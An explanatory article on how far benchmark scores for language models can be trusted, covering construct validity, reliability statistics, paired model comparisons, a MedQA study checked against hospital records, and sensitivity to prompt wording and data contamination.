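# Validity and reliability of benchmarks for generative AI models: data contamination, role-play prompting and measurement equivalence

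## Benchmark scores as measurements

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. An item is a single question, task or questionnaire statement. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a surface and measured elevations from it (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

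Much now depends on benchmark scores. Companies publish them when they release a model, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. They also expect benchmarks to help regulators decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. Scores have also affected funding for AI research in the past. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods on a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from the US defense research agency, and that result helped cause a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, helped end the slump.

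In all these cases, people read the score as a measure of something broader than the test items, such as reasoning, coding skill or the promise of a technique. That interpretation needs evidence beyond the score itself.

### Language models and prompts

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a reply, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

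Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they run it over a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. Web text includes many exam questions, often with their answers underneath. The developers then train the model on examples of good answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model produces answers, people or software reward the better ones, and the developers adjust the parameters to make such answers more likely.

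A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. In a test, it usually contains more than the question, such as formatting instructions, a few solved examples, or a description of a character for the model to play. All of this text affects the model's output probabilities, so changing any part of it can change the answer.

### From one item to a percentage

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. In one of their sample items, from high-school mathematics, the task is to count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The correct answer is B, because the list includes both 25 and 100.

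The prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about the subject, and up to five solved questions may follow. The item and its four options come next, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the tester compares only those of the four option letters. Suppose that B gets 0.48, A gets 0.45, and the correct answer is B. The model scores 1 on this item because B has the highest probability. A slightly different prompt might have made A more probable than B, and the model would have scored 0.

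A model's accuracy is the average of these ones and zeros over the 14,079 test questions, and is shown on leaderboards as a percentage. Random guessing gives about 25 percent. In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 reached 43.9 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expertachievement at roughly 90 percent, partly by an educated guess.

Testers often let a model write out its reasoning and then use software to find the final answer. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a procedure for arithmetic problems in which the software searches the reply for a keyword such as "Answer" and extracts the number. A model that solves the problem but leaves out the keyword can be marked wrong.

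The Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) arranges benchmark results in a response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each item. A leaderboard keeps only the row averages, so it loses the record of which items each model solved. On a five-item test, a model that solves items 1, 2 and 3 and a model that solves items 3, 4 and 5 both score 60 percent, though item 3 is the only one they both solve.

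Questionnaires are scored differently because their items have no right answer. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave models statements such as "I value cooperation over competition" and asked for a rating from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). They recorded the most probable of the five possible replies. The prompt also contained a short self-description for the model to match, such as that of someone who works in an animal shelter. To score a trait, a tester combines the ratings of all the items written for it. Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait, so the tester flips their scale and counts a 5 as a 1.

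### The benchmarks that recur

MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, many of them practice exams. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 42 languages, using professional, volunteer and machine translation. Its annotators also reviewed 2,850 of the English questions and found that 28 percent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

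GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the benchmark's makers chose them from a larger set of 448, keeping a question only if both expert reviewers got it right and most of the skilled non-experts got it wrong. On the full set, the non-experts answered 34 percent of questions correctly, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question.

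GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set aside about 1,000 of the problems for testing. MGSM is a translation of 250 of these test problems. According to *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), paid professionals translated them into ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Thai, and kept the answers in the same numerals.

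SWE-bench tests programming on real repairs. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) filtered about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects down to 2,294 tasks. The model gets a project's code and a description of a bug or requested feature, and must edit the code in response. Software then applies the edit and runs the project's tests, at least one of which failed before the original developers' fix and passed after it. A task counts as resolved if every test for it passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a later version, SWE-bench Verified, as 500 tasks that people checked for clarity and solvability. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists another later version, SWE-bench Pro, among the newer benchmarks with longer and harder tasks.

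The Big Five inventories are personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. They cover extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Serapio-García and colleagues used two of them, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) notes that the IPIP-NEO has 60 items for each trait, some reverse-keyed.

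### The construct and two kinds of error

A construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or agreeableness. People cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from the answers to the test.

Truong and Koyejo compare benchmarks to thermometers. People trust the height of the mercury as a measure of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. No one has an equally good account of how an ability produces a percentage on MMLU. If one model scores 86 percent and another 84, it does not yet follow that the first has more of any underlying ability.

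A simple equation helps to sort out what may have gone into such a number:

observed score = construct + systematic error + random error

The construct term is the score a model would get if only the construct affected its answers. Systematic error shifts the score the same way each time the tester repeats the test. Random error changes from one repetition to the next and averages out to zero.

Suppose a person who weighs 70 kilos owns two bathroom scales. The first always reads two kilos too high, so it shows 72. It is perfectly reliable, because reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when nothing relevant to the construct has changed. But the reading is wrong, and weighing again on the same scale will never reveal the error. The second scale is unreliable and shows 67, 73, 71 and 69 on four tries. These readings average exactly 70, but a single one can be off by three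 kilos.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score, so the same score can support one interpretation and not another. For example, if a scale always reads two kilos too high, a reading of 72 overstates a person's weight but can still show that they have lost a kilo since last month, because the error is the same in both readings. The scale also works for comparing two people, unless one of them is wearing heavy boots. Unreliability is harder to work around: if a reading can jump by three kilos, it cannot show a loss of one. Testers can estimate the size of such jumps with a standard error, and they can draw evidence of validity from several sources, including the content of the test items and the score's relation to other measures.

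Benchmarks contain both errors that affect all models about equally and errors that favor some models over others. Cobbe and colleagues print a sample GSM8K problem about a party with 36 cans of soda. Three guests drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five, which makes 22 cans and leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the total consumed and arrives at 11. Software that relied on this key would mark a correct model wrong on every run, so the error is systematic. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain serious errors, which has little effect on a ranking if it lowers the scores of all the strong models by about the same amount. But a model that had memorized the key would answer 11 and get the point, giving it an advantage over models that solved the problem correctly.

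### Three claims a score can support

If a model gets 900 of 1,000 GSM8K test items right, the narrowest claim a tester can make is that it gave the expected answer to 900 of those particular items, with the prompt and scoring rule used. Even this claim needs checking, as the soda problem shows. To support it, the tester needs a record of the prompt and the replies, software that extracts answers correctly, and a sound answer key.

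People usually want to say more, for instance that the model would solve about 90 percent of other grade-school word problems. To support that claim, the test items must be a fair sample of a defined range of problems, numerous enough, and new to the model. Cobbe and colleagues avoided writing many problems from one template for this reason, because success on near-copies might show only that the model had learned the template. Jimenez and colleagues checked SWE-bench directly by comparing results on older tasks with results on tasks from after the start of 2023. Given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 resolved 4.87 percent of the older tasks and 4.23 percent of the newer ones. Most of the other models also showed little difference; the exception was GPT-4, which they ran on only a quarter of the tasks. These results are decent evidence about further tasks from the same 12 Python projects,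 but not about projects in Java.

The broadest claim based on a benchmark score is that the model has a general ability, such as mathematical reasoning or software engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues made this kind of claim for MMLU when they wrote that high-scoring models "must possess extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability." Such claims need care because a model may be able to state a rule without being able to apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that GPT-3 could spell out the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. Questions about the rule and questions that require using it both look like elementary mathematics, but a test with only the first kind would have led readers to credit GPT-3 with a skill it lacked.

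Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that any benchmark is finite and specific, so it cannot represent something as open-ended as "language understanding," though it may be useful for other purposes. The objection is strongest when nobody can say what would fall outside the ability being tested. It is weaker for a bounded skill like grade-school arithmetic, because a tester can at least describe the whole range of problems and sample from it.

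Developers still make broad claims about their models on the basis of benchmark scores. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model." The page also reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This is better evidence of mathematical ability than the benchmark score, because those problems had no known solutions for the model to learn.

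A lead on a combined benchmark index does not carry over to every kind of work. On the index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

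### Three threats

Three threats to these claims can each add systematic error that repeated testing will not average away. Data contamination is the exposure of a model, in training or during the test, to the test items, their answers or close variants of them, so that it may score by recall. A role-play prompt, or persona prompt, tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person or character, which can shift its score even though its parameters have not changed. Measurement equivalence means that respondents with the same level of the construct get the same expected score whatever their group or language. Where it fails, a gap between two models, between models and people, or between two languages may come from the test itself.

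## Construct validity: whether a benchmark tests the ability it names

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of a particular construct. A "reasoning" benchmark has construct validity if models score higher on it mainly because they reason better.

The term "construct validity" comes from psychology, where a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out in the early 1950s what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagined a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A tester who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence.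 But if the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat at bad news too. More evidence can settle the matter. In the example, ambition would explain the sweating, but not why X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, but hardly at all with students' career aims.

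Similarly, if a company uses a benchmark of math word problems only to predict which model its customers will prefer, it does not matter what the problems measure. Construct validity becomes necessary when someone interprets the score as a measure of reasoning.

Earlier psychologists had listed several types of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) treated them as different sorts of evidence for a single judgment about what the scores mean. No one sort is indispensable, but the evidence as a whole must be convincing.

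### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence shows that the items are a fair sample of the tasks the construct covers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark built from them reveals little about how a model handles large numbers.

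Convergent evidence shows that a test agrees with other tests of the same construct. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Weak agreement doesn't show which benchmark is at fault, and perhaps none is, because their makers may have meant different things by a word like "bias."

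Discriminant evidence shows that a test does not just track some other construct. This evidence is weak for BBQ-accuracy, a benchmark score meant to measure social bias. Desai and colleagues found that its ranking of models was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A model might therefore look less biased just because it is better at reasoning. This matters because BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Ability benchmarks had a similar problem. Results from knowledge tests often agreed with results from reasoning tests about as well as results from different reasoning tests agreed with each other.

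Criterion evidence shows that scores predict an outcome people care about. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, imagines someone choosing a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. That person should check whether models with higher reasoning scores fill in tax forms better.

Most abilities of language models have no trusted measure to check a benchmark against, but an imperfect one is enough to start with if testers keep collecting other kinds of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that thermometers began in the same position. People first accepted the mercury column because it rose when things felt hotter. They later trusted it over their own skin because different observers got the same readings and the readings fitted regular laws, such as the one relating a gas's temperature to its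 pressure. Intelligence tests also started with a rough check of whether children's scores agreed with their teachers' opinions.

### Two ways to fail

A test can leave out part of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. A programming benchmark with only bug fixes underrepresents software engineering, since engineers also design new systems. Scores can also depend on something outside the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance, and most tests have both problems to some extent.

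Irrelevant influences can lower or raise a score. A science test written in difficult prose lowers the scores of people who know the science but read poorly. Language models face a similar obstacle when a benchmark demands a rigid answer format, which Bean and colleagues found in 21 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed. As an example of inflated scores, Messick mentions reading tests with a passage that some test takers already know well. Data contamination gives language models the same unearned advantage.

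Whether an influence on a score is irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill at explaining mathematics should not affect scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it should count in a test of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power," which includes communication. Testers therefore can't tell which influences to exclude until they have defined the construct.

### From "reasoning" to a number

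*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from political science that separates defining the ability from building the test. Its four levels are the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements.

The background concept of reasoning is everything people mean by the word, including proving theorems, arguing legal cases, planning a trip and spotting contradictions. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what counts as reasoning.

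The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the word to something observable. A team might define reasoning as reaching, in several steps, a conclusion that follows from the information in the question. It would then choose indicators, which are the variables to observe. In this case they would be whether the conclusion is correct and whether each step follows from what came before. The team would also decide how to combine them, for instance by giving a point only when both conditions hold. Under this definition, reciting a memorized solution does not count as reasoning. A lawyer or a teacher could dispute the definition without reading any code, which Wallach and colleagues consider a major benefit of writing it down.

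The measurement instruments are what the team needs to apply the definition. Here they might be 500 new puzzles about invented facts, a prompt with instructions to number the steps, instructions for the graders and a formula for the total. The measurements are the resulting scores, such as 410 points out of 500. Before using them, the team looks for the kinds of evidence described above, and it may have to revise the definition.

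Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a background concept, such as reasoning, to the instruments for measuring it. Suppose a team collects 500 math problems, scores only the final answers and calls the result a reasoning benchmark. A model gets the point if it remembers a published solution or makes two errors that cancel out, but not if it sets up the problem perfectly and gets the last multiplication wrong. The team can't say whether these scores are wrong, because it never decided what should count as reasoning.

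StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which test whether language models reproduce stereotypes, relied on crowdworkers without fully defining a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counted as one. In mathematics, the MATH benchmark was designed to measure "problem-solving abilities," while FrontierMath was designed with AI's possible contributions to research in mind, so the two could rank models differently without either being faulty. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence of a more serious problem: some mathematics scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

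Researchers disagree about how much theory the definition needs. Freiesleben wants a network of expected relations, borrowed at first from a well-established theory of human abilities. In this network, reasoning covers tasks such as solving syllogisms, planning, and continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. It should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. If benchmark scores don't fit these relations, either the benchmarks or the theory must change, and he would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

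The psychometrician Denny Borsboom proposes a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the differences in scores. Correlations alone are not enough. Freiesleben answers that nobody can yet show this for language models, because researchers who examine their inner workings have mostly explained narrow behaviors such as addition. He argues that under Borsboom's standard people would have to stop talking about models' abilities, although such talk helps them predict what models will do. He acknowledges that his own proposal also has a weakness, because abilities that occur together in people may not do so in models.

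### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers attend to these matters. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and narrowed them down with a keyword search, a first screening by GPT-4o mini and a manual check. That left 445 papers, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

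About 78 percent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 48 percent of these definitions concerned a contested concept, such as "harmlessness," that has many possible meanings or no clear one. About 43 percent of the benchmarks took at least some of their items from earlier benchmarks, and 38 percent drew on human exams or other existing sources. For 12 percent, the makers used only data that was easy to get. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a small lead was more than luck. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

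These figures describe what the papers report, and a badly documented benchmark may still work well. Coding the papers also required judgment, and two reviewers who independently read 46 of them agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Still, a lack of statistical tests is easy to spot, and mild disagreement among reviewers is very unlikely to have reduced a majority to 16 percent.

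Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. For example, test separately whether models can produce the required answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, by random sampling or a similar method.
4. When reusing a dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
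5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some items private.
6. Use statistics to compare models, and report the uncertainty of each score.
7. Analyze the errors to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity by explaining why the tasks and scoring fit the definition.

They apply this list to GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. Its makers said the problems call for reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic. In the soda problem, one model might misread "three cans each" as three cans in total, while another might understand the story but add 9, 8 and 5 incorrectly. Both would score 0, though one failed at reading and the other at arithmetic.

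GSM8K's makers gave their model a calculator to reduce the effect of arithmetic errors, but other testers may not, and then their scores are not comparable with the original ones. Bean and colleagues suggest changing the benchmark itself so that a model could submit an expression such as 36 − (3 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 5) and the scoring software would calculate the result. They would also have people rate how much reading and how much logic each problem requires. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school math, but that its makers should have explained how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general.

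### A medical benchmark and hospital records

Researchers can collect criterion evidence unusually directly in medicine, because hospitals keep records of doctors' decisions. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) used such records in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* to check MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark made from questions for the US medical licensing exam. Researchers often treat a high MedQA score as proof of medical knowledge.

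For each exam question, the researchers took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten patients at a large academic medical center whose doctors had written that answer into their plans. They tested models on both the exam questions and the patient cases, and calculated how often a model got a patient case right when it had correctly answered the matching exam question.

| Model | MedQA questions correct | Patient cases correct | Patient cases correct when the matching question was correct |
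|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

If MedQA predicted clinical performance perfectly, the last column would be close to 100 percent. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer reveals little about similar real cases. This fits GPT-4, which gained a single point, but the other models gained between 3 and 14 points, so the exam questions did provide some information about which cases a model could handle. They were much worse at showing which model was better. The seven models' ranking on MedQA is practically unrelated to their ranking on patient cases. Llama 3, for example, came second to last on the exam but first on the patient cases.

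The test's content is part of the explanation. A larger share of MedQA's questions are about diagnosis, and a smaller share about treatment, than in real practice. Its case descriptions leave out the irrelevant detail that fills real notes. It also gives a list of possible answers, unlike a patient's chart, and models did worse when the list was longer.

The study is a small demonstration with seven models that are now old. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital notes, so its 28 percent may partly reflect refusals to answer. Matching cases only by the right answer is crude, since two patients with the same diagnosis can have very different symptoms. The doctors' decisions, which served as the answer key, may sometimes have been wrong. These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but another hospital could repeat the procedure with current models and more closely matched cases,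 without sharing its patients' data.

### Ranking models without knowing what the score means

Some researchers think benchmarks can be useful without passing such checks. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and discussed benchmarks in an October 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, accepts most of the criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." But he thinks their success needs explaining. In an essay with the same title as the book, he points out that a model's accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, even a similar one, while the models' ranking tends to stay the same.

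His best evidence comes from image classification. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web images, matching ImageNet's size but making it otherwise as different as they could. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. An engineer choosing between two of those models could rely on the ranking without knowing what a score of 80 percent on ImageNet means about a model's vision.

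Hardt doubts that this stability carries over to language models. The image models in the ImageNot experiment all learned from the same data, whereas developers of language models choose their own, so a weaker model may score higher because its training data included more questions like those in the benchmark. Many language benchmarks also combine different tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the top models.

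One remedy is to give every model the same practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on practice items for the benchmark being tested. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks ranked on average about 76 percent of pairs in the same order before the extra training and 88 percent after.

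This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. However, the models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot train a closed model unless its developer lets them. The result also shows only which model would be best after further training. For someone who plans to use a model without further training, Zhang and colleagues still recommend testing it as it is.

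Even a stable ranking may not reflect the ability a benchmark names. After the equal training, a single statistical factor accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores across benchmarks in subjects as different as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A mathematics benchmark might therefore help a buyer choose a model for medical questions by measuring something that all these tests share. For the same reason, a high rank on it would be weak evidence of mathematical skill in particular.

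Hardt's argument is therefore sufficient when someone only has to choose between models, the models are equally prepared for the test, and there is evidence that the ranking holds for the intended work. The gaps between the models' scores must also be larger than the errors in the test. Hu (2026) reports in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the gaps between neighboring systems in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified are smaller than these errors.

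The argument does not help anyone deciding whether a model is good enough to use. A hospital could have learned from the study of patient records that Llama 3 was the best of the seven models, but it would also have needed to know that Llama 3 was wrong in more than half the cases.

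## Reliability: how much a score moves when the model has not changed

A tester who runs the same model on the same benchmark twice may get two different scores. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, notes that the difference can be larger than the published gap between two competing models. Some of the difference is due to chance, and the rest is due to the tester's choices.

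| Source of variation | What can change |
|---|---|
| Items drawn | Another 500 questions on the same subject would be slightly easier or harder |
| Random sampling of answers | The model solves a problem on one run and fails on the next |
| Prompt wording | "What is the capital of Peru?" becomes "Name Peru's capital"; a role-play prompt is a more drastic change |
| Option order | The correct answer moves from B to D |
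| Answer extraction | The scoring software misses a correct answer in an unexpected format |
| Software around the model | A coding model gets better tools, more time or another try |
| Access route | The tester uses a company's chatbot instead of its programming interface |

Repeating a test with the same settings measures only the effect of random sampling. The other factors in the table stay fixed from run to run, so a score can look stable and still shift when someone else words the questions differently.

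### The standard error

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of 500 items correctly. The standard error estimates how much that percentage would typically vary if the tester had drawn other items of the same kind. When each item scores 0 or 1, the formula is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the proportion correct and n is the number of items. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, either way, so the model's accuracy on all such items could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5 to 83.5 percent. Halving this uncertainty takes four times as many items.

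Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. It also warns that the simple formula underestimates this error when items come in related groups. MGSM's 2,500 questions, for example, are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in Bengali will often fail on it in Thai too. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for one model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

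Such errors seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical testing software reports standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. Corrected for this, a reported margin of 3.5 points would be about 6 to 9 points.

### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose model A gets 400 of the 500 items right and model B gets 385, a gap of 3 percentage points. If a tester treats the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 2.6 points. The 95 percent interval then extends about 5 points on either side of that gap, so B might well be the better model.

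But both models answered the same items. Suppose both were right on 370 and both wrong on 85, and that they disagreed on the other 45, with A right on 30 and B on 15. For each item, the tester subtracts B's score from A's, which gives +1 for 30 items, −1 for 15 and 0 for the remaining 455. The average difference is still 3 points, but its standard error is now √((0.09 − 0.03²)/500), or 1.3 points, where 0.09 is the share of items on which the models disagree. The interval shrinks to 2.6 points either way. A's lead is probably between 0.4 and 5.6 points, so it is unlikely to be luck.

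Pairing helps because a hard set of items lowers both scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares it to giving two students the same exam. If one student gets 60 percent on last year's exam and another gets 50 percent on this year's, last year's questions may have been easier. Giving both students the same exam rules out that explanation. The more the two models' correct and incorrect answers fall on the same items, the more pairing reduces the error. Pairing requires no extra testing if the results for each item are available.

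Pairing does not remove the randomness in the models' answers. Wang measured the noise from random answers and from the choice of items across many benchmarks, and found that random answers usually cause more noise in paired comparisons. Testers can reduce the noise from random answers by running each item several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the tester treats their results as separate samples. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

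Testers can also stop the answers from varying, with less computation, by setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens, to 0. The model then picks the most probable token every time. Truong and Koyejo recommend this, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. In his example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false items correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. At temperature 0, the model always gets an item right if its chance was above 50 percent and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. The score no longer changes between runs, but it is as imprecise an estimate of performance on other items as the score from a single run at the normal temperature, and averaging repeated runs can no longer improve it. Temperature 0 is therefore useful for checking someone else's result,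 but the stable score can look more precise than it is.

For multiple-choice items, Miller suggests using the probability the model gives the correct option as the score. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.48 and a wrong one 0.45 would score 0.48 instead of 1. If a small change to the prompt swapped the two probabilities, its score would fall by 0.03 instead of a full point.

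Leaderboards make the problem harder because they compare many models at once. Six models form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 comparisons were independent, at least one pair would more likely than not show a "significant" difference at the usual 5 percent level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both a paired analysis and a correction for the number of comparisons.

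Many published score gaps between models are small. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models. On GSM8K, 38 percent of model pairs differed by no more than 2 percent of the range between the best and worst scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, 9 percent of pairs were that close.

### Agreement between items and between runs

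Cronbach's alpha, the most widely used reliability statistic, measures how strongly the items in a test vary together across respondents. For a test with M items, the formula is:

α = M/(M − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances/variance of the total scores)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a test has four items and half the models get each one right, each item has a variance of 0.25, and the item variances sum to 1. If the same half of the models solves all four items, every total score is either 0 or 4, the variance of the totals is 4, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 1/4) = 1. If success on one item is unrelated to success on the others, the variance of the totals is 1, and alpha is 0.

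Alpha also rises with the length of the test. Truong and Koyejo give a standard formula by which doubling the length of a 50-item test with a reliability of 0.80 raises its reliability to 0.89, provided the new items are like the old ones. A benchmark with thousands of items can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only weakly related to one another.

A high alpha does not prove validity, because items can vary together for the wrong reason. Truong and Koyejo point out that a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might be measuring contamination. If some models were trained on the items and others were not, the first group would do better on all of them, and scores on the items would be strongly correlated. A habit of agreeing with every statement can have the same effect on a questionnaire. Their most extreme example is a test made of 1,000 copies of one easy question, which would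 be extremely consistent but almost worthless.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) defines test-retest agreement as the average probability that two runs on the same item give the same result, right or wrong. If a model solves an item on four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs agree, so the agreement is 60 percent. A model that fails the item on all five runs has 100 percent agreement.

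### Rewording the questions

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) studied how question wording affects the answers of 34 models. They took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, and had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each, keeping the answer options and their order the same. They always recorded a model's most probable answer, so random sampling did not affect the results. The models still gave, on average, at least two different answers to 15 to 30 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

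Most models also scored lower when the wording varied. The researchers built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly picking one of the six wordings for each question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording than with these mixtures, five scored about the same and one scored lower.

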